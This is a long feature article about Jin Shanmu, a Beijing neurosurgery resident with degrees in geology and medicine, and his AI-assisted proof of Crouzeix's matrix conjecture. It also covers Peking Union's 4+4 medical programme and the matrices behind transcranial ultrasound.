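# Jin Shanmu's path from geology and medicine to proving the Crouzeix conjecture

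## Who Jin Shanmu is and what he proved

Jin Shanmu is a neurosurgery resident and postdoctoral researcher at Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing. His first degree is in geology and his doctorate is in medicine. On 27 July 2026 he posted a preprint (a paper made public before journal review) with a proof of Crouzeix's conjecture, a statement about matrices that the French mathematician Michel Crouzeix proposed in 2004. The key argument of the proof came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a large language model that OpenAI had released less than three weeks earlier.

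One of the first specialists to read the paper was Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University. For a year he had occasionally asked ChatGPT to prove the conjecture, and had usually received an argument that contained an error or stalled at a crucial step. When he tried again on 30 July, ChatGPT searched the web and returned a link to Jin's preprint. Townsend described his reaction in China Newsweek's *协和医院医生，攻克22年数学难题* (2026) ("Peking Union doctor cracks a 22-year-old maths problem"), which the portal NetEase also carried. Jin had written up the decisive step rather briefly, and Townsend's first thought was that if it was true, somebody ought to have proved the conjecture years ago. He also assumed that Jin had systematic training in advanced mathematics, and learned only later about his background in geology and medicine.

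Jin formally studied only the basic mathematics courses that science and engineering undergraduates take, according to his own account in the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *中国医生用GPT-5.6破解22年数学难题，Crouzeix本人确认正确* (2026). He taught himself the rest. A mathematician who discussed the case in Washington University in St. Louis' *What Does the AI Proof of Crouzeix's Conjecture Mean for Research Mathematics?* thought the way the proof came about deserved as much attention as the result, because the decisive part emerged while the AI model ran on its own for about sixteen hours. By 14 August, the story had reached the general press, and Yicai Global (2026) reported that Crouzeix had checked the manuscript thoroughly and believed it correct.

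The dates for Jin's path vary in reliability. Those up to 2024 come from Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia, via IT之家. The later ones come mostly from China Newsweek and the preprints themselves, including Jin's earlier preprint on a related question, *Degeneracy of the Operator-Valued Poisson Kernel near the Numerical Range Boundary* (2026). *A Solution to Crouzeix's Conjecture* (Lorist and Schwenninger, 2026), which presents another proof found at almost the same time, also supports the date of Jin's proof, citing it as first posted on 27 July. China Newsweek dates the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to 9 July, but Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* dates the full public release to Friday, 10 July.

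| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Jin enters Peking University to study geology |
| 2020 | He moves to medicine through Peking Union Medical College's "4+4" programme for graduates of other subjects |
| 2024 | He becomes a postdoctoral researcher in neurosurgery |
| February 2026 | He posts his earlier preprint on numerical ranges |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 27 July 2026 | Jin posts the first version of his proof |
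| 30 July 2026 | Townsend comes across it and starts checking |
| 4 August 2026 | Lorist and Schwenninger post their proof |
| 7 August 2026 | Jin posts the fourth version |
| 14 August 2026 | Newspapers and news sites pick up the story |
| 1 September 2026 | Jin posts a further preprint that takes the subject beyond the original conjecture |

### What the conjecture states

Multiplying a vector x by a square matrix A gives another vector, Ax, which may be longer or shorter than x. The spectral norm of A, written ‖A‖, is the largest factor by which A can stretch any vector. It is the usual measure of how big a matrix is.

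A polynomial can also take a matrix as its input. Substituting A for z in p(z) = z² − 3z + 2, and multiplying the constant term by the identity matrix I, gives p(A) = A² − 3A + 2I. This is another matrix with its own spectral norm, and Crouzeix's conjecture is about how large that norm can get. A computer can calculate the norm for one small matrix and one polynomial. Mathematicians want a bound that holds for every polynomial and that they can find from the values of p at complex numbers, without computing p(A).

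Crouzeix used a region of the complex plane, the numerical range W(A), to stand in for the matrix A. It consists of all the complex numbers x\*Ax, where x is a vector of length one and x\* is x written as a row with each entry replaced by its complex conjugate. The region is convex by the classical Toeplitz–Hausdorff theorem, so it has no dents or holes. It also contains every eigenvalue λ of A, because if Ax = λx and x has length one, then x\*Ax = λ.

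The conjecture is that for every square complex matrix A and every polynomial p,

‖p(A)‖ ≤ 2 · max |p(z)|, with the maximum taken over all z in W(A).

The constant 2 works for matrices of every size and polynomials of every degree. Proving a single bound for all matrix sizes is most of the difficulty, because a bound that can grow with the matrix is far easier to prove. Specialists call a region a K-spectral set for A if the norm of f(A) is always at most K times the largest absolute value of the function f on the region. Jin's 2026 preprint is therefore titled *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set*. His theorem also holds for any function that is holomorphic (differentiable in the complex sense) on a neighbourhood of W(A), such as the exponential, and it extends to bounded operators on infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces.

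No constant smaller than 2 works, as a small example shows. Jin uses the same one as Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Crouzeix's Conjecture*. Let A be the 2×2 matrix with top row (0, 1) and bottom row (0, 0), and let p(z) = z, so that p(A) = A.

- Write x = (a, b) with |a|² + |b|² = 1. Then Ax = (b, 0), whose length is |b|. That is at most 1, and it equals 1 for x = (0, 1). So ‖A‖ = 1.
- The number x\*Ax is the conjugate of a times b, and its absolute value is |a||b|. When the squares of two non-negative numbers add up to 1, their product is at most 1/2, with equality when both are 1/√2. The phases of a and b are free, so the numbers x\*Ax fill the whole disc of radius 1/2 around zero.

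The largest value of |z| on that disc is 1/2, and the norm is 1, twice as much, so any constant below 2 would fail for this matrix.

### Why the eigenvalues are not enough

For some matrices, the eigenvalues are enough to determine ‖p(A)‖, and the numerical range isn't needed. These are the normal matrices, which have a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Real symmetric matrices are a familiar example. In the coordinates defined by its eigenvectors, a normal matrix A multiplies each coordinate by the corresponding eigenvalue λ. The matrix p(A) therefore multiplies each coordinate by p(λ), and ‖p(A)‖ is exactly the largest |p(λ)|.

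A non-normal matrix has no full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues alone do not show how large functions of it can be. The 2×2 matrix above is an extreme example. Its norm is 1, not the 0 one would guess from its only eigenvalue, which is 0. For a less extreme example, let B have top row (0.9, 1) and bottom row (0, 0.8). Its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.8, so high powers of B shrink towards zero, but B⁶ still stretches some vectors by a factor of nearly 2.8. An estimate from the eigenvalues would be about 0.9⁶, or 0.53. The stretching occurs because the two eigenvectors lie less than six degrees apart. A vector of ordinary length can therefore be the difference of two very long eigenvectors that almost cancel, and they no longer do so once B has shrunk them at different rates.

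An old way to repair the eigenvalue estimate is to multiply it by a factor that measures how far the eigenvectors are from perpendicular. This factor can be arbitrarily large, and it does not exist for a matrix with too few eigenvectors, like the first example. The numerical range needs no such correction. Byun and Park (2026) write in *Numerical ranges of non-normal random matrices* that it plays a central role in describing the effects of non-normality that the eigenvalues miss. For B it is an ellipse that reaches out to about 1.35, well past the eigenvalues, so Crouzeix's inequality bounds the norm of B⁶ by 2 × 1.35⁶, or roughly 12. This is well above 2.8 because the bound has to cover the worst case, and it can be quite loose for a given matrix and polynomial.

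The guarantee is useful to people who analyse iterative solvers, which handle systems of equations Ax = b that are too large to solve directly by starting from a guess and improving it step by step. In GMRES, a standard iterative solver, the error that remains in the equations after k steps (the residual) equals p(A) times the initial residual, where p is a polynomial of degree at most k with p(0) = 1. GMRES uses the polynomial that makes the residual smallest, so every p of this form gives an upper bound on the residual's size after k steps, namely 2 · max |p(z)| times its initial size, with the maximum taken over W(A).

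If W(A) lies inside the disc of radius 1/2 around the point 1, then p(z) = (1 − z)ᵏ is at most (1/2)ᵏ in absolute value there, and after ten steps the residual is at most 2/1024, or about 0.2 percent, of its original size. The argument fails if W(A) contains zero, because p(0) = 1 makes the maximum at least 1. The same reasoning works for functions of matrices. If a program replaces f(A) with a simpler s(A), where s is a polynomial or a suitable rational function, the error is at most twice the largest gap between f and s on W(A). *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* cites GMRES and the related rational Krylov methods as the places where such estimates matter.

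These applications were possible before Jin's proof because a slightly larger constant had been available since 2017. With that constant, the ceiling in the ten-step example is 0.24 percent instead of 0.2 percent. In *UT'er kraakt twintig jaar oud wiskundeprobleem* (ter Denge, 2026), Felix Schwenninger of the University of Twente, who co-wrote the second proof, said that ordinary people will notice little of the result and that its importance is to mathematics itself.

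### From 11.08 to 2

In 1999, Bernard and François Delyon showed that the numerical range is always a K-spectral set for some K, but their K depended on the shape of the region. In 2004, Crouzeix proved the inequality with the constant 2 for 2×2 matrices and conjectured that the same constant works for all sizes. (Ter Denge's interview dates the problem to 2007, but the mathematical papers all cite the 2004 article.) In 2007, he published the first constant that covers every matrix, 11.08.

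Ten years later Crouzeix and César Palencia, of the University of Valladolid, brought it down to 1 + √2, about 2.414. Jin credits this bound to their joint paper in the *SIAM Journal on Matrix Analysis and Applications*, and so do Lorist and Schwenninger and Badea, O'Loughlin and Virtanen (2026), in *On the abstract approach to spectral constants*. By 29 August 2017, Ransford and Schwenninger (2017) had already given a shorter proof of one of the paper's main ingredients, in *Remarks on the Crouzeix–Palencia proof*. IT之家 instead attributes the bound to a week of work by leading experts at a 2017 workshop of the American Institute of Mathematics. The specialist literature does not support that account, though a workshop may well have taken up the conjecture that year.

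| Year | Constant | Who | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2 | Crouzeix | 2×2 matrices; conjectured for all |
| 2007 | 11.08 | Crouzeix | all matrices |
| 2017 | 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414 | Crouzeix and Palencia | all matrices |
| 2026 | 2 | Jin; then Lorist and Schwenninger | all matrices |

Few people seem to have doubted that 2 was the right number. Greenbaum and Overton (2016), in *Numerical Investigation of Crouzeix's Conjecture*, searched for counterexamples by computer. They used an optimisation program to adjust the polynomial and the matrix together, making the ratio of the two quantities in the inequality, max |p(z)| divided by ‖p(A)‖, as small as possible. A pair with a ratio below 0.5, the value in the 2×2 example, would have refuted the conjecture, but Jin's theorem now rules out any such pair.

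Some special cases of the conjecture were settled from the start. When the numerical range is a disc, the constant 2 follows from work that Okubo and Ando published in 1975. Mathematicians later proved the conjecture for other special families of matrices, including perturbed Jordan blocks in 2012, a class of weighted shifts in 2013 and certain tridiagonal 3×3 matrices in 2018.

The best proven universal constant stayed at 1 + √2, about 2.414, from 2017 until July 2026. Ransford and Schwenninger showed that the abstract lemma at the heart of the 2017 argument cannot by itself give a smaller constant, so some further ingredient was necessary. IT之家 writes that there was no substantial progress after 2017, which is a little unfair. In 2025 Malman, Mashreghi, O'Loughlin and Ransford proved that no matrix reaches 1 + √2, and that a strictly smaller constant works for a numerical range of any one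 fixed shape. But they also constructed very thin quadrilaterals for which their improved bounds approach 1 + √2, so these bounds did not lower the universal constant, which has to cover all shapes at once.

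## From a geology degree to a medical doctorate

The outline of Jin's education is better supported than the dates. China Newsweek cites public records for his time at Peking University and in the 4+4 programme at Peking Union Medical College, and Townsend told the magazine that his first degree was in geology. Jin is now a resident at the college's hospital, training in a specialty under supervision. He declined the magazine's repeated interview requests, so most of what the press has printed about his education is second-hand.

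The dates for Jin's start in geology (2016), move to medicine (2020) and postdoctoral post (2024) all come from Baidu Baike, which users can edit. IT之家 cites no other source for them, or for a geological field trip to the Southern Alps that Jin reportedly joined in 2019. The three dates are consistent with each other, because a Chinese bachelor's degree in science normally takes four years and the 4+4 programme takes four more. This is weak evidence, though, because anyone who knew one date could have worked out the others.

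### How the programme chooses its students

Most Chinese doctors begin medicine straight from school. They take either a five-year bachelor's degree followed by three years of postgraduate study, or a single eight-year course that ends in a doctorate. The 4+4 programme is for people who already have a degree in another subject. Peking Union wanted to train all its doctors this way when it opened in 1917, but Chinese universities could not supply enough graduates with the necessary science, so the college chose an eight-year course instead. It revived the idea with a pilot in 2018 and took its first 17 students in 2019. Shanghai Jiao Tong University had been running a similar course since 2002.

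A report by China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) from May 2025 describes the selection in detail. Its basic requirements come from the 2019 admissions brochure, one year before Jin's reported entry:

1. **University.** Applicants needed a degree from a university in the top 50 of either the QS or the Times world ranking. Peking University stood at about 30th in both.
2. **Science credits.** They needed at least 66 credits in biology, chemistry, physics, mathematics and logical thinking, including at least 15 in biology.
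3. **Grades and English.** They needed a grade average of at least 3.6 out of 4.0, or a place in the top 30 percent of their year, and proof of their English.
4. **References.** Two academics in medical subjects, of at least associate professor rank, had to recommend them.
5. **Written test.** Those who passed the first review sat the college's own examination, modelled on the American Medical College Admission Test (MCAT). It tested scientific knowledge, critical thinking and problem-solving.
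6. **Interviews.** Candidates went through a series of short interviews and then met a panel of experts. The interviewers looked at their psychological traits, their adaptability and how well they understood a doctor's work.

The biology credits were probably the hard part for a geologist. Geology students usually take some mathematics, physics and chemistry anyway, but they have less reason to study biology. Medical school applicants in the United States face similar course requirements, and a medical student there told China Newsweek that his biology major had covered about 80 percent of them. He said students of economics or art would normally need two to three years to fit in the extra courses.

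The college dropped the fixed grade requirement from 2020, so if Baidu Baike has the year right, that rule did not apply to Jin. It also widened the ranking threshold to the top 100, accepted references from biomedical scientists more generally from 2022, and added the top 20 American liberal arts colleges in 2023.

The programme is open to graduates in other subjects but mostly recruits biologists. Of the 148 students it admitted between 2019 and 2023, 104 had degrees in biology or a related field. Another 24 came from other sciences, such as mathematics, physics, chemistry and psychology, and this group would presumably include a geologist. The remaining 20 were 14 engineers, three economists, two graduates in agriculture and one in literature. Jin's route was therefore unusual even within the programme, though hardly unique.

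### Four years of medicine

In the first year, students learn the basic medical sciences in ten modules on the body's organs and systems. The college created these by reorganizing eleven traditional courses, which taught subjects such as anatomy and physiology separately. The second year covers the main clinical subjects, still divided by hospital department. Students spend the third and fourth years on the wards, rotating between departments, and they do research throughout.

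Peking Union's eight-year students take longer to reach the same point. They spend two and a half years at Tsinghua University studying mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, then a year and a half on basic medical theory. They start clinical courses and hospital work in the fifth year and spend the last eight months on research and a thesis.

| | Peking Union 4+4 | Peking Union eight-year course | American medical school |
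|---|---|---|---|
| Students enter | after a bachelor's degree | from secondary school | after a bachelor's degree |
| Preparatory science | during the first degree | two and a half years at Tsinghua | during the first degree |
| Entrance test | the college's own | national university entrance examination | MCAT, the same for all applicants |
| Medical training | four years | five and a half years | four years |
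| Research | throughout the four years | mainly the last eight months | optional; a research doctorate takes three or four more years |

The "4+4" course has a year and a half less medical training than the eight-year course, though its name might suggest a difference of four years. Li Junran, who entered the eight-year course in 2015, told China Newsweek that the compression makes the theory only moderately more demanding, because students on the longer course had always thought the theory could be shorter. He expected students to have more trouble doing clinical work and research at the same time.

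American schools largely avoid that conflict by separating clinical training from research training. Their medical doctorate, the MD, is a professional qualification, and doctors who want a research career can take a separate doctorate afterwards. Peng Zhiyong, who heads intensive care at Zhongnan Hospital in Wuhan and used to work at the University of Pittsburgh, complained that Chinese medical education mixes the two, so some people learn neither properly.

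The mixture helps explain why a trainee brain surgeon was doing research. According to Li, the leading Chinese medical schools generally began to require at least one paper in an indexed international journal for graduation with the class that entered in 2020, as Jin reportedly did. One paper would not be enough to get a job at many of the better hospitals. Jin's doctorate was in medicine, but he took it when young Chinese doctors were under strong pressure to publish.

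### The 2025 dispute over the programme

The programme became a national controversy in spring 2025 because of another doctor's case. The China-Japan Friendship Hospital in Beijing dismissed an associate chief physician for personal misconduct after he was accused of affairs with several women. One was a resident who might have earned her medical degree through the programme, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing Hospital Scandal Sparks Debate About Pilot Medical Degree Program* (2025). Public attention soon moved from his conduct to her qualifications. China Newsweek's article on the proof mentions that Jin attended the programme but does not connect him with the dispute.

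The resident had studied economics at Barnard College in New York and belonged to the first class of 2019. That year's list of eligible universities included Columbia University, with which Barnard is affiliated, but not Barnard itself. Barnard became eligible in 2023, when the medical college extended the list to liberal arts colleges. Critics asked how she had been admitted and whether she had completed the science credits.

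More broadly, they complained that the selection left room for favouritism. Peking Union sets its own written test, and several experts doubted that it was as hard as the MCAT, which every American applicant takes. Applicants to the 4+4 programme also do not sit the national examination for postgraduate study. Some people also thought that requiring references from medical professors favoured the children of doctors. Experts replied that American schools expect such letters too, but that applicants there usually earn them by volunteering in hospitals for long periods, and that China has no comparable system.

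The other worry was whether four years could produce a competent doctor. The best evidence came from Peking Union's own researchers, who found no significant difference in academic results between 4+4 students and those on the eight-year course, but found that the 4+4 students had somewhat weaker clinical skills and research output. An AI-generated summary published with Caixin Global's article gives figures that appear to come from the same study. It says that 95.2 percent of the 4+4 students passed the medical licensing examination, compared with 98.5 percent of the eight-year students, and that the 4+4 students had published an average of 2.8 papers each, compared with 4.1.

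The summary dates the study to April 2024, but China Newsweek dates it to April 2025. The later date is more plausible because the study covers students admitted up to 2024. Even by April 2025, only students admitted in 2019 and 2020 would have had time to complete four years, so the gap in pass rates may be due to one or two people. The finding on clinical skills is harder to dismiss, particularly because students said crowded timetables limited their practical training.

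Few of the doctors China Newsweek interviewed wanted to abolish the programme. Peng thought that graduates in their twenties make a better-informed career choice than school-leavers, some of whom find out too late that they dislike medicine. He supported the model provided selection was strict. Lin Jianhao, an orthopaedic specialist at Peking University People's Hospital, also welcomed recruits from other subjects, but he wanted the programme to fail weak students and guard against the trading of favours. Several experts added that doctors gain most of their clinical experience during residency, and that residency should last at least three years whichever degree they hold.

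A professor close to the college proposed a simple way to settle both questions. Peking Union could publish the resident's credits and her test and interview results, along with 4+4 graduates' results in the national examination at the end of residency, so that they could be compared fairly with everyone else. A journalist from the business news outlet Yicai asked the college's president about the programme, but he had not replied by the time of publication. The National Health Commission announced on 1 May that it had set up an inquiry into the physician, the resident and the institutions involved.

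The programme let Jin move from geology to medicine without starting again as an undergraduate. According to the summary in Caixin Global, teaching staff credited its students with interdisciplinary strengths but also found that their research skills varied widely.

### How much mathematics Jin was taught

Jin seems to have said that his formal training ended with basic undergraduate courses in an email to Townsend and Anne Greenbaum, a mathematician at the University of Washington. The AI news outlet Xinzhiyuan, in an article on NetEase (网易), quotes him as telling them that he had taught himself everything else. IT之家 attributes the statement to an interview. An email is more likely, because the same article describes the two mathematicians publishing their correspondence with him.

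A Chinese science student's basic mathematics courses usually cover calculus, linear algebra and perhaps some probability. These courses rarely mention numerical ranges, but they teach enough to understand what Crouzeix's conjecture claims. A first course in linear algebra covers matrix multiplication and eigenvalues, and the definition of the numerical range requires little more than complex numbers and the length of a vector. Specialists, however, had been working on the problem with operator theory far beyond these courses, so someone with only this training might be unable to read most of the papers about it.

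Medical school is unlikely to have closed the gap in Jin's mathematical training. Mathematics counted towards the 66 science credits, but biology had the highest minimum, followed by chemistry and physics. An applicant could therefore meet the requirement with fairly little mathematics, all of it from the first degree. The four years of medicine, as China Newsweek describes them, include no mathematics course. Students on the eight-year course, by contrast, study mathematics at Tsinghua before they start medicine. If the Baidu Baike dates are right, Jin's last mathematics class was at least six years before the proof.

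Accounts of Jin's mathematical training differ slightly. In an essay excerpted on the American blog Kottke, Townsend and Greenbaum write of "someone with no specialized training in mathematics". The commentary from Washington University in St. Louis refers more cautiously to "relatively little formal mathematical training". Xinzhiyuan claims that Jin's career had nothing to do with mathematics. This is an exaggeration, since Jin had a science degree and had to show university credits in mathematics and physics to get into medical school.

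These descriptions probably all come from what Jin told Townsend and Greenbaum, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond his own account. That account does fit what is known of his two degrees, neither of which would normally have involved matrix analysis. He first encountered that subject later, through his research on sending ultrasound through the skull.

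## Ultrasound through the skull and the matrices behind it

Transcranial ultrasound lets doctors image or treat the brain through the intact skull. No published account seems to explain which part of Jin's research on it needed matrices, but the field uses many, including some of the non-normal kind that makes Crouzeix's conjecture interesting.

### What doctors use it for

In *Ultrasound Imaging of Brain with Machine Learning*, Berkowitz counts Karl Dussik, who imaged human brains in the 1940s, among the pioneers of medical ultrasound. Modern brain ultrasound for adults works much like a pregnancy scan. A probe on the side of the head sends short pulses, and a computer builds a picture from the echoes.

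Walter (2024) explains in *成人脑实质的经颅超声检查* ("Transcranial ultrasound of the adult brain") that neurologists use such pictures to diagnose and follow neurodegenerative diseases. Intensive care staff use them to watch for bleeding, fluid build-up, and a shift of the brain's midline, which suggests that something is pressing on one side. The equipment is portable and is less affected by patient movement than magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) or computed tomography (CT). It also shows some abnormalities deep in the brain that other scanners miss. Surgeons can watch an electrode or catheter as they insert it, which is probably the diagnostic use closest to Jin's specialty. Two of the three translators who put Walter's chapter into Chinese work in the ultrasound department of Jin's hospital, though that does not show that he worked with them.

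Ultrasound can also treat the brain. Many weak beams enter the head from different directions and meet at one point, where their combined heat destroys the tissue. An MRI scanner tracks the temperature at the target. A review in the hospital's medical journal, *磁共振引导聚焦超声在中枢神经系统疾病中的应用* ("Magnetic resonance-guided focused ultrasound in diseases of the central nervous system"), covers research on and treatment of conditions including tremor, Parkinson's disease and brain tumours. Focused ultrasound can also open the blood-brain barrier, the lining of the brain's blood vessels that keeps most drugs out.

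At lower intensities, sound can stimulate nerve cells without destroying them. *Transcranial focused ultrasound precise neuromodulation* (Jin, Pei and colleagues, 2024) describes poor spatial precision as an obstacle to this use. (The first author is Jin Jie, not Jin Shanmu.) Some tasks need less precision than others. A doctor can tell from a rather blurred picture that the midline has moved, but a surgeon who wants to destroy a few millimetres of tissue has to heat the right spot.

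### What bone does to the sound

Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in soft tissue and about 2,800 in bone. Bone is also denser, at very roughly 1,900 kilograms per cubic metre compared with 1,000 for tissue. These differences cause several problems.

The most obvious is reflection. The share of a wave's energy that bounces off a boundary depends on the product of density and sound speed on each side. With the figures above, a wave that meets the skull head-on loses about 31 percent of its energy to reflection at the outer surface. The same share of the remainder bounces off the inner surface, so a little under half gets through. An echo must also cross the skull on its way back, which leaves about 22 percent. This estimate ignores absorption, which turns more of the sound into heat, and waves that bounce around inside the bone before getting out.

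Bone also bends the sound. A wave that arrives 20 degrees away from head-on continues through the bone at about 40 degrees. Because the skull is curved and uneven, the wave can leave in a different direction from the one in which it arrived. If the skull were a flat plate of even thickness, the wave would bend back on the way out and only shift slightly to one side. At arrival angles beyond about 32 degrees, the ordinary pressure wave does not enter the bone, although part of its energy can still cross as a sideways vibration.

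Uneven thickness also causes a timing problem, which is often the hardest to fix. Suppose two waves start together and travel the same distance to a target, but one crosses a millimetre more bone and a millimetre less soft tissue.

- Sound takes 0.67 microseconds to cross a millimetre of soft tissue.
- It takes 0.36 microseconds to cross a millimetre of bone.
- The wave that crossed more bone therefore arrives about 0.31 microseconds early.

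At a frequency of 1 megahertz (MHz), one cycle lasts one microsecond, so the two waves are almost a third of a cycle out of step and partly cancel instead of adding up. If half the sound reaching the target has crossed the extra millimetre, the intensity there falls to 32 percent of what it would be if the waves were in step. If the extra is 1.6 millimetres, the waves are half a cycle apart and the target gets almost nothing. The lost energy goes elsewhere, which blurs the focus.

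| Frequency | Wavelength in soft tissue | Shift from 1 mm of extra bone | Intensity at the target if half the sound is shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 MHz | 6 mm | 0.08 cycle | 94% |
| 0.5 MHz | 3 mm | 0.15 cycle | 78% |
| 1 MHz | 1.5 mm | 0.31 cycle | 32% |
| 2 MHz | 0.75 mm | 0.62 cycle | 13% |

Bone absorbs lower frequencies less, and its unevenness distorts them less. But ultrasound cannot easily pick out details much smaller than its wavelength, so lower frequencies give a coarser picture and a wider focus. Doctors avoid some of these problems by imaging through the temple, where the bone is thin. In some people even the temple lets too little sound through, and a surgeon who needs beams from all directions has to send most of them through thicker bone.

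### From an array to a matrix

An ultrasound array is a set of small transducers that can each send and receive sound. At a single frequency, one complex number describes the wave at a transducer. Its absolute value gives the wave's strength, and its angle gives the position in the cycle. A list of these numbers, one for each transducer, is a vector.

To measure how the head responds, an operator fires transducer 1 alone and records the echo at every transducer, then does the same with transducer 2, and so on. The echo that transducer i picks up when transducer j fires goes into row i and column j of a matrix K. If the operator sends any pattern x from the whole array, the array receives Kx. Some arrays used for treatment have 1,024 transducers, which gives K just over a million entries at each frequency.

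The skull distorts this matrix. In the simplest model, the bone is a thin layer close to the array that shifts the wave at each transducer by a fixed fraction of a cycle. A diagonal matrix D holds those shifts, and the sound crosses the bone on the way in and on the way out, so

K = D K₀ D,

where K₀ is the matrix the array would have recorded without a skull. Undoing the distortion means multiplying by the inverse of D on both sides. In practice this is just a set of delays. A transducer above an extra millimetre of bone has to fire 0.31 microseconds late, and the computer has to delay its recordings by the same amount.

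The calculation is easy once D is known, but the operator measures only K, and both the skull and the brain behind it are unknown. If there were a small sound source at the target, the array could record its signal and the shifts could be read off directly, but doctors can rarely justify putting one inside a patient's brain. Some methods rely on finding a pattern of shifts that many nearby targets share, because sound from all of them passes through roughly the same bone. Others calculate the shifts from a separate measurement of the skull.

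The model is also too simple because real bone is several millimetres thick and sound spreads sideways inside it. Sound that enters below one transducer can come out below its neighbour. D then has entries off the diagonal, and targets in different parts of the brain need different corrections.

### When these matrices are non-normal

Normality is defined only for square matrices. The matrix that takes signals from 1,024 transducers to 10,000 points in the brain isn't square, so it has no eigenvalues or eigenvectors. The echo matrix K is square, and it is symmetric because sound takes the same time and loses the same energy going from transducer i to transducer j as it does going back. A symmetric matrix of real numbers is always normal, but K has complex entries, so it may not be. If X holds the real parts of its entries and Y the imaginary parts, K is normal exactly when XY = YX, and there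 is no reason to expect a measured echo matrix to meet this condition.

Two transducers are enough to show how the skull can cause this. Put them at the same distance from one small reflector, with no bone in the way, and choose the units and the starting point of the cycle so that every echo is 1. Then K₀ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). It is normal, and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. Now put an extra 0.8 millimetres of bone under the second transducer. At 1 MHz this shifts the wave by a quarter of a cycle each way, which multiplies it by i. (Whether it is i or −i depends on a sign convention and makes no difference here.) The new matrix has rows

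(1, i) and (i, −1).

Multiplying this matrix by itself gives zero, so both of its eigenvalues are 0. Its norm is still 2, because a little under a millimetre of bone shifts the waves without changing their strength. In suitable coordinates, the matrix is twice the 2×2 example that shows the constant in Crouzeix's conjecture cannot be smaller than 2. Its numerical range is the disc of radius 1 around zero, and its norm is twice that radius. The bone has therefore turned an ordinary matrix into one of the worst cases for the theorem, where the two sides of the inequality are equal.

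Physically, the zero means that if the array records an echo and plays it back unchanged, the two waves cancel at the reflector and no second echo returns. If the array plays the echo backwards in time, each wave's shift cancels out and the waves arrive together. Engineers have used time reversal this way for decades. It leads to the matrix K\*K, where K\* is the conjugate transpose of K. This matrix equals its own conjugate transpose, so it is always normal.

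Non-normality causes less trouble in ultrasound than the example suggests, probably because engineers who analyse echo matrices mostly use singular values. These measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in a set of perpendicular directions, and unlike the eigenvalues, they stay the same when D only shifts the waves. Crouzeix's inequality is useful to someone who needs a polynomial or another function of a non-normal matrix, which focusing a beam does not usually require.

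### Estimating the skull, with and without AI

Tian, Olmstead and colleagues (2023) write in *Transcranial Phase Correction Using Pulse-echo Ultrasound and Deep Learning* that a correction requires the thickness of the skull from place to place and the speed of sound in it. A CT scan can supply the thickness and a reasonable guess at the speed, but it exposes the patient to radiation, and Berkowitz adds that existing techniques can be slow. Getting both numbers from the skull's ultrasound echoes would be more convenient.

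The obvious method, timing the echoes from the outer and inner surfaces, cannot separate the bone's thickness from its sound speed. The echoes arrive 5 microseconds apart if the bone is 7 millimetres thick and carries sound at 2,800 metres per second, but also if it is 6.5 millimetres thick and carries sound at 2,600 metres per second. The corrections for these two skulls differ by a third of a microsecond, or a third of a cycle at 1 MHz, so a wrong guess can leave an error as large as the one from an extra millimetre of bone.

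The full recordings contain more information than that single delay, including the shape of the echoes and how they change from one transducer to the next. A researcher can simulate many skulls of known thickness and sound speed, calculate the echoes from each, and train a neural network to estimate those two properties from the echoes. Tian and colleagues tested deep learning for this in a two-dimensional simulation. The work that Berkowitz describes also estimated thickness from echoes. A simulation is a fairly easy test, since the programmer decides how the bone behaves, and living bone may behave differently.

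By 2025, researchers had applied the approach to physical models. One group made artificial pieces of skull in a range of thicknesses, with small inclusions that imitated pores, and used machine learning to estimate thickness and porosity from the ultrasound signals. Porosity matters because the spongy middle layer of the skull scatters sound and changes its speed. Other researchers have trained neural networks to outline structures in brain images taken through implants that let ultrasound pass. Imaging through an implant avoids the bone instead of correcting for it, so it only helps patients who need an implant anyway.

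Recent Chinese projects are further along as equipment, but it is less clear how much AI they use. A team under Zhang Yachao at the Suzhou Institute of Biomedical Engineering and Technology combines ultrasound with light, which makes red blood cells give off sound of their own. Zhang compares the skull to a sandstorm that knocks light and sound off their straight paths, in 紫牛新闻's *给大脑做无创B超！光电脑机接口，探测大脑深层“密码”* (2026) ("A non-invasive ultrasound scan of the brain"). The team is working on three remedies:

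1. **Chemicals** that make the scalp and skull let more light and sound through. One of them is tartrazine, a yellow food colouring.
2. **Algorithms** that use the team's own hardware and mathematical models to correct the distorted signals.
3. **Replacement materials** for patients who lose part of the skull after an accident or a tumour operation.

The team has imaged blood vessels, blood oxygen and nerve activity together in rodents, whose skulls are far thinner than ours. Most of the difficulty of imaging through adult human bone remains. The newspaper does not report whether the correction algorithm uses machine learning.

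Kunwei Technology (鲲为科技), a company in Shenzhen, uses a lower ultrasound frequency to get through the skull, then tries to recover the lost detail by computation. Its first prototype, in 2021, needed four seconds to produce a rough image. The company obtained a Chinese registration certificate for brain ultrasound in 2024 and European certification in 2025, according to 钛媒体's *拿下4亿融资，这家深圳公司攻克超声穿颅读脑* ("Shenzhen company that reads the brain through the skull raises 400 million"). The article says that graphics processors and "models" restore the resolution, but these models could be neural networks or ordinary models of how sound travels. Its claim that nobody had done this before deserves some caution because the article is about the company raising money.

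### Jin's own ultrasound research

Very little is known about what Jin did in this field. Brief searches for "Shanmu Jin" in PubMed (the main index of medical papers), on arXiv and on the wider web found no medical or ultrasound paper by him. He may have published under another spelling, in a Chinese journal, or as one of many authors. His affiliations could also make his work harder to trace. His February preprint lists Peking Union Medical College Hospital as his institution but gives a Peking University email address.

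He has probably published something, since young Chinese doctors are under pressure to do so. But without a paper, there is no way to tell whether he worked on imaging or treatment, whether he studied patients or animals or only ran simulations, or what he found.

Jin's use of AI in mathematics is well documented, but there is no evidence that he used it in his medical work. Other researchers in transcranial ultrasound train networks on skull echoes, but nothing on record shows that Jin learned to work with AI this way. Training a small network to estimate bone thickness is also a very different skill from instructing a language model to prove a theorem.

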